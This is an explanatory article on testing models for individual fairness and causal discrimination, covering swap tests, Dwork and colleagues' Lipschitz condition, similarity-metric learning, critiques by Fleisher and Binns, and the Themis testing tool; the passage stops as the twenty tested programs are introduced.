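# Individual fairness and causal discrimination: testing whether a model's output changes with protected attributes

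## What is compared when a protected attribute is changed

Banks, employers and universities use statistical models to sort applicants, and these models can treat people unequally because of their race, sex, age or disability. A protected attribute is a characteristic like these that should not decide the outcome, for legal or ethical reasons. *Fairness Definitions Explained* (Verma and Rubin, 2018) reports that more than twenty definitions of fairness have been proposed for such models. Most of the prominent ones compare groups, but individual fairness and causal discrimination concern individual applicants. Individual fairness requires that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gave the first formal definition. A model shows causal discrimination when at least one pair of inputs that differ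 only in the protected attribute gets different outputs. The term comes from *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017).

### The swap test

A classifier is a model that puts each applicant into a class, such as "approve" or "refuse". It is a function f(x, a) that outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, where a is the protected attribute and x is everything else on the application. For a loan, x might include income, savings, credit history, employment and the amount requested.

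A swap test runs the model twice on one application. The tester records f(x, a), replaces a with another value a′, leaves x alone, and records f(x, a′). If the outputs differ, the change of attribute made the difference, since nothing else moved. (This takes for granted that the model gives the same answer to the same input every time. Where it doesn't, the tester has to run each version repeatedly before a difference means anything.)

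The more familiar check is to compare approval rates, for example whether the model approved men and women equally often among last year's applicants. Equal rates of favourable outcomes across groups are called statistical parity. But the men and the women also have different x, so a gap in rates can come from a, from x, or from both. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a loan program that uses only income and savings. If older applicants earn and save more on average, the program approves more of them. If it hypothetically approves 60 of 100 older applicants and 35 of 100 younger ones, the approval rates are 25 points apart, but a swap test finds no difference because changing an applicant's age never changes the output.

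### Counting the changes

Swapping the protected attribute for one applicant shows only whether the model's output changes for that applicant. To get a result for a whole pool, the tester has to combine the individual results, and the two ways of doing this can give very different answers.

Take 100 applicants and a race attribute with two values, green and purple. The tester runs every application once as green and once as purple, with these results:

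| Output as green | Output as purple | Applicants |
|---|---|---|
| approved | approved | 40 |
| refused | approved | 12 |
| approved | refused | 12 |
| refused | refused | 36 |

When the attribute changes from green to purple, 12 of the 100 applicants gain approval and 12 lose it. The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs whose output changes in either direction when the attribute changes, so it is 24% here. The net gap is the average output under one value minus the average under the other. The model approves 52 applicants as green and 52 as purple, so the net gap is zero.

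If a share g of applicants gain from the change and a share l lose, the score is g + l and the net gap is g − l. The size of the net gap therefore cannot exceed the score, and the two are equal in size only when all the changes go in the same direction. With a score of 24%, the net gap can be anywhere from 24 points in favour of purple to 24 points in favour of green.

The relevant number depends on the complaint. Each of the 24 applicants whose result changed with race has a grievance, but the net gap does not reflect any of them. The score does not show which group comes out ahead. A tester who reports only one of these numbers omits information that a regulator or a rejected applicant would want.

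Swapping a protected attribute can change equal numbers of decisions in each direction even when the rule is plainly unfair. Galhotra and colleagues describe a program that approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Approval rates are equal, so statistical parity holds. Suppose a swap test changes each applicant's color, savings are distributed the same way in both groups, and each applicant keeps the same lottery number, drawn in advance, in both runs. Then 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of applicants would be approved as green but rejected as purple, because they have enough savings but the wrong lottery number. Another 21% would be approved only as purple, because they have the right number but too little saved. The score, the share of applicants whose decision changes, is therefore 42%, although the net gap is zero.

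*Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) gives a smaller example with two women and two men, all 26, single, and with the same education and experience. One woman and one man get the job. The hiring rate is one half for each sex, even among people with identical x, but each person hired has a rejected counterpart of the other sex. The example is slightly odd because the two women are also identical to each other, so no fixed function f(x, a) could hire one and reject the other. It fits a hiring panel, or a model with some randomness, better than an ordinary classifier.

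The net gap compares the same 100 applications before and after the attribute is changed, whereas a gap in approval rates compares real groups, each with its own incomes and savings, so the two gaps can differ. In the age example above, the score and the net gap are both zero, but the approval rates differ by 25 points.

### What each definition holds fixed

The definitions that recur in this field differ mostly in what happens to x when a changes.

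| Term | Meaning | Does x stay fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal discrimination | At least one pair of inputs that differ only in a gets different outputs. | Yes |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model's inputs leave out a. | Yes |
| Individual fairness | People who are similar for the task receive similar outcomes. | Not necessarily; the two people may differ in x |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision would be the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that membership causes changed too. | No; whatever a affects changes with it |
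| Statistical parity | Groups receive favourable outcomes at equal rates. | No; each group comes with its own x |

Individual fairness depends on a similarity metric, which measures how different two people are for the task. The formal condition limits how much their outcomes may differ based on that distance. Verma and Rubin show that individual fairness reduces to a swap test under one very strict metric, in which two applicants are at distance 0 if they agree on everything except sex and at distance 1 otherwise. Only applicants at distance 0 must then receive the same decision. A less strict metric could also require equal treatment for two applicants who differ in some other attribute that has no bearing on the loan, but a swap test alone never compares them.

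Fairness through unawareness is the easiest standard to meet, because removing a from the inputs reduces f(x, a) to f(x), and changing a can no longer alter the output. But other inputs, such as a postcode or a college, can act as proxies by carrying information about a protected attribute. Galhotra and colleagues cite the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose areas for free same-day delivery. It did not explicitly use race, but it excluded minority neighbourhoods, often when every neighbourhood around them had the service, because other inputs correlated with race. A test that changed only race could not have detected this, since race was not an input.

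Counterfactual fairness is the definition people most often confuse with the swap test. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, hold constant only what the protected attribute does not cause. Suppose women in some trade have short work records because employers used to pass them over. A swap test changes a female applicant's sex to male but keeps her short record. The counterfactual version also changes the record to the longer one she would have had as a man. Working out that record takes a causal model, an explicit account of which characteristics influence which others.

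Even specialists confuse counterfactual fairness with a swap test. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, illustrates counterfactual fairness with a loan decision that stays the same when race or gender changes "provided all other attributes remain constant", which taken literally describes a swap test. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), Silva, one of the four people who proposed the original definition, objects to confusing counterfactual fairness with demographic parity or with unawareness. He gives a worked counterexample in which a predictor satisfies demographic parity (also called statistical parity) without being counterfactually fair. He also calls unawareness about as different from counterfactual fairness as anything could be, because the whole motive for counterfactual fairness was that other variables carry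 the implications of the protected attribute.

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which means using a neutral rule that harms one group more, without sufficient justification. A failed swap test is relevant to disparate treatment. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, the plaintiff in such a case must show that the defendant used the attribute, directly or through a proxy, to reach the decision. A disparate impact claim usually starts with a gap in approval rates.

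That second route has recently narrowed in lending. A federal rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in effect since July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate impact liability, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Disparate impact claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws. Consumer Finance Monitor, in *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), therefore expects the largest effects in credit cards, personal loans and much car finance. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). While the rule stands, federal credit law outside housing offers little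 recourse against a model that passes every swap test but still refuses one group far more often.

### Why testers like it

Many measures of fairness require a record of who turned out to deserve approval. For example, checking whether a model is equally accurate for men and women requires knowing who repaid the loan or did well in the job, but a lender never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Verma and Rubin observe that most of the valuable statistical measures assume verified outcomes. The training data contain these outcomes, but it is unclear whether later applicants resemble the people in those data. A swap test, which changes an applicant's protected attribute and compares the model's two outputs, doesn't need verified outcomes because the outputs should match whatever the right decision is for that applicant.

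Galhotra and colleagues treat software as a black box, so the tester also needs no access to the model's workings. The tester only has to know what a valid application looks like, submit some, and read the results. The method can therefore be used on a vendor's product whose code is secret, or on a neural network whose internal numbers can't be read as rules.

Changing a protected attribute in a model's input is a real experiment, because the tester can change that one field, leave the others exactly as they were, and rerun the model. Human decisions can't be tested this way, since no one can change an applicant's race and repeat the interview. The nearest equivalent is the paired test, or correspondence audit, which submits matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the applicant's name.

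### What counts as the rest, and what counts as a change

Few real loan applicants match on every field except sex, so the tester usually has to invent the second applicant in each pair, as Verma and Rubin did. The invented applicant may have a combination of attributes that is very rare in real people. For example, changing only an applicant's age can produce a teenager with a doctorate, because education is correlated with age.

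A tester therefore has to decide which features belong to x, the part of the input that stays fixed. Makhlouf and colleagues describe the case of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, which built an automated screening system from records of its earlier manual decisions. The human screeners had rejected applications with poor English, more of which came from non-native speakers. The system learned to associate race, birthplace and address with a lower chance of acceptance, and the bias persisted after the applicants' English had improved. Changing only race would miss any bias that operates through birthplace and address, while changing all three would catch more bias but would no longer test race alone. In other settings, such as insurance, a company might have a defensible reason to use an address.

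Changing the attribute also has no settled meaning. It could mean editing a database field, changing a name that merely suggests a group, or imagining that the person had always belonged to the other group. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that anyone who asks what would have happened if a person had been of another race must first choose which imagined worlds to consider and how to judge which of them is close to the actual world. The woman with the short work record has two possible male counterparts, one with the same record and one with a longer record. A model that marks down all short records equally treats her the same as the first man and worse than the second, and running the model more times will not show which man is the right comparison.

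## Individual fairness in loan advertising

Under Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness, someone specifies how different each pair of people is for the task, and the model may treat the two no more differently than that. This makes explicit the choice of whom to compare an applicant with, which a swap test cannot determine. Their main example is an advertising network that decides which credit card offers people see.

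The example comes from a 2010 *Wall Street Journal* article about a tracking network called x+1. The network recorded visitors' browsing, location and shopping, and put each visitor into one of 66 categories. One category, "White Picket Fences", covered people aged 25 to 44 with children, some college education and a median household income a little above $50,000. Capital One, a bank, used the category to choose which card to show and on what terms. The danger is steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of a minority towards worse credit offers. Steering is hard for visitors to notice because they are never shown the better card, and so are never refused it.

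Dwork and colleagues don't trust the bank to be fair, so they leave the sorting to the network. The bank states how much it would gain or lose from each category for each visitor, and the network assigns the categories under a fairness condition. If the bank then acts on the category alone, it cannot undo the fairness, because any rule that uses only the category keeps similar visitors' chances at least as close as they were. (A bank with its own data on the visitor is another matter.)

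### The condition

For a person x, let M(x) be the chances of each outcome, for example a 70% chance of seeing the premium card and a 30% chance of seeing the basic one. The similarity metric d(x, y) gives the distance between two people for the task, and D gives the distance between their two sets of chances. A model is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Two people at distance 0 must have identical chances, and two people at distance 0.1 may have chances that differ by up to 0.1. The condition sets only an upper limit, so a model may treat two very different people the same.

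The condition uses chances because it would be nearly useless if applied to yes/no decisions. Suppose loan applicants form a line from weakest to strongest, each at distance 0.01 from the next. If the model can only approve or reject, neighbours must get the same decision, so everyone in the line must too. With chances, the approval rate can rise by one percentage point per step. *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that where applicants vary continuously, the only yes/no rules that meet the condition give everybody the same decision.

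The drawback is that two identical visitors can end up with different cards, and it isn't obvious when a lottery makes that acceptable. Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, recounts Dwork's puzzle about ten convicted people and five prison beds. Drawing five names for prison seems unacceptable. Yet people tolerate a court that hears the ten cases in random order, imprisons the first five and releases the rest because the prison is full. Each person has a 50% chance of prison either way, so both procedures meet the condition equally.

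Dwork and colleagues offer two choices for D, total variation distance and relative distance. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two people's chances, taken over all outcomes. With two outcomes, it is the difference in approval chances, so 90% and 70% are 0.2 apart. Relative distance is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two people's chances of the same outcome, which makes it much stricter about rare outcomes. If one visitor has a 2% chance of seeing the best card and another has a 1% chance, their total variation distance is only 0.01, but their relative distance is log 2, or about 0.69.

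### What the lender does under the condition

Many models meet the condition, and the lender chooses among them by assigning a loss to each outcome for each person. A computer then looks for the chances that minimize the average expected loss while every pair satisfies the condition. The loss and the limits are both linear in the unknown chances, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. It can still get large, since 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chances meets the condition under any metric.

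Two applicants, A and B, are at distance 0.1 and have approval chances pA and pB. The lender loses 1 if it refuses A, who would repay, and 2 if it approves B, who would not. Its expected loss is (1 − pA) + 2pB. If total variation is the output distance, pA and pB can differ by at most 0.1 under individual fairness.

| Policy | pA | pB | Expected loss | Meets the condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
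| Approve A, refuse B | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Approve A, nearly always approve B | 1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Optimum under the condition | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |

Raising both chances by one percentage point reduces the lender's loss by 0.01 on A and increases it by 0.02 on B, so the lender lowers both chances as far as it can. The optimum is pA = 0.1 and pB = 0. A good applicant faces a 90% chance of refusal because she resembles a bad one, and the lender meets the condition by refusing almost everyone. The result is slightly worse with the relative distance, because any nonzero chance for A is infinitely larger than B's zero, so the lender minimizes its loss by refusing both.

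If approving B costs the lender only 0.5, the lender does best with pA = 1 and pB = 0.9. A's chance of approval rises from 10% to 100%, even though the applicants and the metric are the same. This can happen because the condition limits only how much the two applicants' chances differ, and the lender chooses how high those chances are.

### Similar treatment and equal rates

Dwork and colleagues prefer their condition to statistical parity because a model can approve groups at equal rates and still treat individuals badly. They give three examples, in which S is the protected group.

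In one example, the culture of group S steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented students into finance, while everyone else does the reverse. An organisation that doesn't know this recruits economics students at equal rates from both groups, and so selects the less talented members of S. Its rule never uses group membership, so it would also pass a swap test. In another example, a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of S, at the required rate, so that their poor results will justify refusing S later. In a milder version, a firm interviews enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but takes little care to find the best ones. In the last example, an advertisement reaches both groups equally often, but it is shown to members of S who are likely to want the product and to non-members who almost certainly don't, so nearly all the customers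 come from S.

The condition stops the bad-faith firm if the metric reflects qualifications, because a qualified member of S is then close to a qualified person outside S, and the two must have similar chances of seeing the ad.

Dwork and colleagues use the Earthmover distance to determine when similar treatment also produces equal rates. Each group can be pictured as a pile of earth spread over the space of possible applicants, with more earth where the group has more people. The Earthmover distance between S and another group T is the smallest average distance the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other. If no two people are more than 1 apart, and D is the total variation distance, the largest gap in rates that the condition allows between S and T equals this distance.

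The first half of the theorem follows from pairing each part of S with a part of T so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. The chances of two people in a pair can differ by at most the distance between them, so the average gap between the groups is at most that average distance. The second half, which is harder to prove, is that some model meeting the condition produces a gap that large. Similar treatment therefore guarantees roughly equal rates only when the metric places the two groups close together.

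Their loan example shows what happens when it doesn't. S is a tenth of the population, and the metric splits everyone by something like credit score. People on the same side of the split are very close together, and people on opposite sides are far apart. For 1,000 people, the proportions in the example give these numbers:

| Group | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|
| S | 90 | 10 |
| T | 90 | 810 |

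The lender shows an attractive loan to people with higher scores and a less attractive one to everyone else, so 10% of S and 90% of T see the better offer. If the higher and lower scorers are at distance 1 from each other, the Earthmover distance between S and T is 0.8, and the condition allows the full gap of 80 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues grant that this can seem fair, since people who are better able to repay get the better terms. But a lender hostile to S could replace the weaker offer with an insulting message that drives customers away. It would lose 90% of S and only 10% of T while still treating similar people similarly.

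Imposing statistical parity here causes a different problem. Suppose for simplicity that everyone in S has a lower score. The lender must treat the lower scorers in T like S, so it can equalize the two groups' rates only by treating the higher scorers in T like S too. Everyone then has the same chances, and the lender cannot use its information about repayment.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise called fair affirmative action. It applies the condition within S and within T but not between them, and requires equal rates for the two groups. The procedure matches each member of S with a probability distribution over members of T, chosen so that S as a whole covers T evenly and the total distance is as small as possible. It then solves the linear program for T alone, counting the lender's losses on S as well, and gives each member of S the average treatment of her matches. Because the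 matching favours short distances, it also gives some protection against a firm that deliberately picks the wrong members of S.

### The swap test as a special case

The formula shows why Verma and Rubin's strict metric, with distance 0 between applicants who differ only in the protected attribute and distance 1 between all others, turns individual fairness into a swap test. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the condition constrains only the pairs at distance 0, which must have identical chances. A model meets it exactly when it shows no causal discrimination. (Dwork and colleagues apply the condition only to real people, so a swap test with invented applicants checks more than they require.)

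A metric may instead take group membership into account, and then individual fairness can conflict with the swap test. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, imagines a college that concludes that adversity lowers group A applicants' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, by an average of 100 points. The college therefore treats an A applicant with 1500 as similar to a B applicant with 1600. If the distance between them is 0, individual fairness requires that they have the same chance of admission. But if the college also prefers 1600 to 1500 within group B, then an A applicant with 1500 has a better chance than a B applicant with 1500. Changing only the group changes the output, so the college fails the swap test even though it is individually fair under its own metric.

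Dwork and colleagues had this sort of adjustment in mind, and mention that some admissions offices already add points for disadvantaged students. "Awareness" in their paper's title refers to the metric, which can use what is known about a person's group. In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that methods that require identical results when a sensitive attribute changes lack this advantage, because they rule out corrective policies from the start.

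### Who supplies the metric

Engineers can train a model to respect a given metric, and for some neural networks they can prove that it does, but getting the metric is harder. Dwork and colleagues expect a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organisation to propose one, publicly and with continual revision. They call the availability of a metric one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and accept that in practice it will be society's best current approximation. They also point out that lenders already use metrics, such as credit scores, without calling them that. But if past discrimination lowered the scores of S, a metric built from those scores puts S far from T and permits the 80-point gap.

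Fifteen years after individual fairness was proposed, the main obstacle to using it is still deciding how to measure similarity between people. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) describes the principle as usable only after someone has specified a meaningful comparison. Ben-David and colleagues criticize the definition because it "outsources" the problem of fair decisions to the search for a similarity function. They add that practitioners often use whatever metric is at hand, without arguing that it captures what matters for the task.

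*Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes getting the metric from a human "fairness arbiter", someone who knows the task, has no explicit biases, and can recognise similarity without having to define it. People find it hard to put a consistent number on similarity, so most questions have the form "is applicant a closer to b or to c?" The procedure picks a reference applicant r and uses these comparisons to sort everyone else by distance from r. For 1,000 applicants, this takes roughly 10,000 questions, or about 83 hours at half a minute each. The arbiter then answers a much smaller number of numerical questions, which are used to assign distances to the sorted list. The arbiter gives the distance from r to the first and last person, and if the two numbers are too far apart, the procedure splits the list in half and repeats this step for each half.

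The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their distances from r. If x is 0.3 from r and y is 0.5 from r, then x and y must be at least 0.2 apart. Apart from a small rounding error, the estimate never exceeds the true distance. Underestimating is safe because a shorter distance makes the condition stricter, but the estimate can be far too low. Two applicants who are both 0.4 from r get an estimate of 0, when the true distance could be as much as 0.8. Ilvento therefore uses several reference applicants and keeps the largest estimate for each pair. The main results assume one arbiter, or several who always agree, with fixed and consistent opinions. A relaxed version tolerates some error in the numbers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide.

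*Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues, 2020) presents two methods for learning a fairness metric from examples. Both represent each person or word as a list of numbers and learn which directions of difference should count. FACE takes a group of examples that ought to be equivalent, finds the directions in which they vary most, and ignores those directions. EXPLORE takes pairs that people have labelled comparable or not and fits a metric that predicts the labels. FACE does better when the examples really are equivalent, while EXPLORE handles disagreement and noise better.

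They tried both methods on word embeddings, the numerical representations of words that language software uses. They chose 1,200 popular baby names from New York as equivalent examples, since software that screens résumés should treat all names alike. The embeddings showed seven unwanted associations under ordinary distances, such as one between European-American names and pleasant words. Each method removed five of the seven at its best setting, but neither removed the association of male terms with mathematics and female terms with the arts.

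Mukherjee and colleagues also used EXPLORE to train a classifier that predicts which of 48,842 people earn more than $50,000. An ordinary classifier gave consistent predictions across gender and race 86.5% of the time, and the new one did so about 99% of the time. Balanced accuracy, which weights the two income classes equally, fell from 82.9% to about 79%. That is a large gain in consistency for a modest loss of accuracy, but it depends on which people counted as comparable. They treated a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same income bracket. If an employer pays a woman $45,000 for work that earns a man $55,000, this rule labels the two incomparable, and the metric learns to treat the underpayment as a relevant difference.

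Other researchers have asked people different questions. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) learns a metric from people's judgments of single predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, because records of such judgments may be easier to find than comparisons. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) sets out an experiment on whether the metric for such predictions should include race. Crowdworkers see pairs of people whom a similarity function rates as very alike, and judge whether their outcomes are fair. If a function that uses race conflicts with these judgments significantly more often than one that doesn't, the metric should leave race out.

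Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, return to the "closer to b or to c?" questions but allow for randomness in the answers. They prove that their algorithm converges quickly to the true metric, and in their experiments a model that was fair under the estimated metric was similarly fair under the true one. Their method removes much of the need for a perfectly consistent arbiter, but it still assumes that the answers reflect a true metric of a particular mathematical form.

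Even with a better metric, an auditor who looks only at similar pairs needs a cutoff for what counts as similar. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) points out that most research leaves this cutoff vague, which makes evaluations inconsistent. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) avoids the need for a metric by using maxmin fairness, under which nobody's chance of a good outcome could rise without lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. That seems to suit sharing places among people with equal claims, but a lender has legitimate reasons to distinguish between applicants and would still need a rule for which reasons count.

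### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher thinks individual fairness is a useful tool but denies that it can define fairness. His simplest counterexample is an admissions system that rejects every application. The system treats similar people similarly because it treats everyone the same, but applicants who could have succeeded have a legitimate complaint. The lender that gave A a 10% chance is a less extreme version of this case.

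One reply is that rejecting everyone is wrong but not unfair. Ben-David and colleagues take this kind of view, holding that a decision about one person can be right or wrong but is fair or unfair only in comparison with decisions about others. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who called the system unfair would not seem to be misusing the word, and that on John Rawls's influential account, justice is fairness. He also argues that even if the reply is correct, it leaves defenders of individual fairness with a serious problem, because their definition would allow plainly impermissible decisions. This last argument is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "fair".

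In a case from Ben-David and colleagues, a model approves one of many similar applicants and refuses the rest, so each refused applicant can point to the approved one as evidence of unfair treatment. The repair that changes the fewest decisions is to refuse the approved applicant too, which removes all the complaints but leaves nobody better off. Ben-David and colleagues also object that the original condition doesn't identify which person in a pair treated unequally was mistreated, which a court or a rejected applicant would want to know.

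Fleisher's next objection is that averaging many arbiters' judgments removes random error but not a bias that most of them share. If most arbiters read a gap in a mother's work record as more serious than the same gap in a father's, asking more arbiters only gives a more precise estimate of that biased judgment. Proofs of convergence don't help, since the algorithm converges to whatever the arbiters' answers reflect. Fleisher recommends checking group rates alongside any learned metric, since they may reveal a shared bias.

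He also argues that the metric depends on moral judgments that the condition cannot supply. He compares two university admissions models. One learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants, and it predicts success accurately because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores to offset possible bias in the test and less access to preparation. Each model is individually fair under some metric. Deciding which one is actually fair requires already knowing when it is fair to use race, which is the question the definition was supposed to answer.

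Defenders can reply that the metric is still useful for collecting such judgments and applying them consistently. Fleisher accepts this for tasks where a coherent metric exists, and it seems enough to justify using the method. If a lender publishes its metric, others can detect when the lender violates it.

Fleisher's final objection is that some tasks have no coherent metric. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions and has the same grades and test scores. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points, and the committee still can't choose. Fleisher measures each applicant's distance from an ideal student. Because the committee can't choose, Bridget must be as far from the ideal as Claire both before and after the retake. But the retake clearly moved Claire closer to the ideal, so no set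 of distances fits all three comparisons.

This looks like the weakest of the four arguments. It assumes that a committee that can't choose between two applicants must place them at exactly the same distance from the ideal, but the condition doesn't require equal distances. The two Claires could be 0.01 apart, with Bridget anywhere in a range around them, and the model would still have to give all three similar chances. Fleisher could fairly answer that any particular number for Bridget is arbitrary. He considers replacing the numbers with a partial ranking, but notes that a ranking doesn't measure the size of the differences, so it would constrain a model less.

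### Binns on the conflict with group fairness

Binns argues that when individual and group fairness seem to conflict, as they often do, people actually disagree about why the groups differ, and that either kind of measure can express either view. For example, an employer that adjusts its model to interview more women may turn away a man who is as qualified as some of the women it invites.

In his lending example, a bank's records show that men repay more often than women. Suppose the bank finds that its clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines, and that more of the women were single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it decides that these things should not count against future applicants, it could require equal approval rates or adjust the similarity metric so that a woman with a somewhat worse record counts as similar to a man with a better one. Under either policy, a man could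 complain that he lost his loan to a less qualified woman. If the differences instead come from choices for which people are responsible, the bank could use the records as they stand or require equal calibration, a group measure under which a predicted 80% chance of repayment must be equally reliable for men and women.

| Why the groups differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Unadjusted metric | Equal calibration |
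| Unjust structures | Metric adjusted for group | Statistical parity |

On this view, the conflict people notice is between the unadjusted metric and statistical parity, which sit in different rows. The Earthmover theorem supports this. Parity had such serious drawbacks in the loan example because the metric put S far from T. A lender that blamed the difference in scores on injustice would adjust the metric to bring the groups closer together. Treating similar applicants similarly would then bring the groups' approval rates closer too. Dwork and colleagues similarly suggest finding the metric nearest to the original that puts the groups a short Earthmover distance apart.

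Binns also rejects the idea that individual fairness treats people as individuals in any deep sense. The model gives everyone with the same recorded features the same prediction, based on what earlier people with those features did. Someone who objects to all generalisation should object to this too, and perhaps to using a model at all.

The argument shows that the two kinds of measure need not rest on different principles, but it gives a bank less help in making a decision. Binns admits that it is difficult, both empirically and politically, to find out how much of a gap comes from choice and how much from circumstance, and the usual answer is probably some of each. In that case, an unadjusted metric is too harsh on the disadvantaged group, full parity may overcorrect, and the right adjustment depends on an estimate that the two sides will dispute. Fleisher advises using both kinds of measure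 together, and *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) also treats them as complementary and keeps a separate measure for each.

An adjusted metric also has a drawback that statistical parity alone need not have. If the bank counts a woman with two late payments as similar to a man with one, changing only the sex on an application can change the decision. The bank's model will then fail a swap test on sex, which is evidence of disparate treatment in US law, even though the bank adjusted the metric to undo its clerks' favouritism.

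## Causal discrimination in twenty income and credit programs

Testing a model for individual fairness requires a similarity metric. The causal discrimination score doesn't need one, because it compares each application with copies of itself in which only protected attributes are changed. Galhotra and colleagues defined the score, built a tool called Themis to estimate it, and ran the tool on twenty programs that predict income or credit risk. Some of the programs designed to be fair had high discrimination scores. But the scores come from randomly generated applicants, so they can differ a lot from what real applicants would experience.

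### The definition

Let K be the set of all possible applications to a program f, and let A be the attribute or set of attributes being tested. The causal discrimination score for A is the fraction of applications k in K for which some application k′ in K differs from k only in A and gets a different output, f(k) ≠ f(k′).

If a tester changes an applicant's race to four other values and only one of them changes the decision, the application still counts in full toward the causal discrimination score. An attribute with many values therefore has more chances to change the decision than an attribute with two, so scores for country of birth and sex aren't directly comparable.

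Themis also estimates a group score, which is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest. Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, give an example of a loan program small enough to check both scores by hand. It uses only race and income:

| Income | Green or orange applicants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $50,000 | refused | approved |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | approved | refused |
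| Over $100,000 | approved | approved |

If incomes are spread evenly over the three brackets, the program approves two-thirds of every race, and the group score for race is zero. But in the two lower brackets a change of race can always reverse the decision, so the causal score is two-thirds, which Themis estimated at 66.9%. Themis also found a gap of about 50 points between income brackets, and a lender might well want that gap. Themis can't determine which attributes should affect the decision, so the tester has to choose them.

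### How Themis estimates the score

Any realistic program has too many possible applications to run them all, so Themis works from a sample. The tester supplies a list of the program's inputs and the values each can take, along with an acceptable margin of error and a confidence level. Themis then does the following:

1. It draws an application at random, with every allowed value of every input equally likely, and runs the program on it.
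2. It changes the attribute under test to each of its other values in turn and reruns the program. For a set of attributes, it tries every other combination of their values.
3. As soon as one output differs from the original, it adds one to a count and moves on to the next application.
4. After a minimum number of draws, it divides the count by the number of draws r to get the estimated score p. It stops when z√(p(1−p)/r) is smaller than the margin the tester asked for.

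The number z depends on the confidence level and is about 2.58 for 99%. With a margin of 5 percentage points, estimating a true score of 50% takes about 664 draws, and estimating a score of 11% takes about 260. Themis also saves every output, so it never runs the same application twice.

The stopping formula fails when Themis finds no changes. Both p and the calculated margin are then zero, which implies perfect certainty after any number of draws, so the minimum number of draws matters. If a program's true score is 3%, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 draws will find no changes.

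### Why larger sets of attributes score higher

A tester who doesn't know which attributes to worry about can use Themis to find every set of attributes whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. The census programs in the experiment take 13 inputs, which form 8,191 non-empty sets.

Themis can skip many of these because adding an attribute to a set never lowers its score. If changing race alone reverses the decision on an application, that application also counts toward the score for race and sex together, because that score covers changes to race, sex or both. Themis tests single attributes first, then pairs, then larger sets, and skips any set that contains a smaller set already over the threshold. If one of the 13 inputs exceeds the threshold by itself, Themis can skip 4,095 larger sets.

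Galhotra and colleagues measured how much skipping reduced the number of tests in a search for sets with scores of at least 75%. For the causal score, the average reduction was a factor of 148. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 735, and a few programs account for most of the average. The geometric mean, which gives extreme values less weight, was 26.4. The reduction is largest when small sets score highly. For one credit program, Themis needed 3,413 tests with a threshold of 70% but only 10 with a threshold of 60%.

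Under the same rule, a set of attributes must score at least as high as any smaller set it contains, which makes scores for combinations easy to misread. One program scored 11.2% for sex, 36.1% for marital status, 36.6% for race and 77.2% for all three together. Galhotra and colleagues compare the 11.2% with the 77.2% and conclude that the program looks fair overall while discriminating heavily within subgroups. But the three separate scores add up to 83.9%, so the combined score could arise without the attributes interacting at all.

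### What the twenty programs did

Twelve of the programs predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using the Adult dataset of about 45,000 people from the US census. The other eight predict whether a person is a good or bad credit risk, using the German Credit dataset of 1,000 people, which has no race field and has faults in how it records sex.

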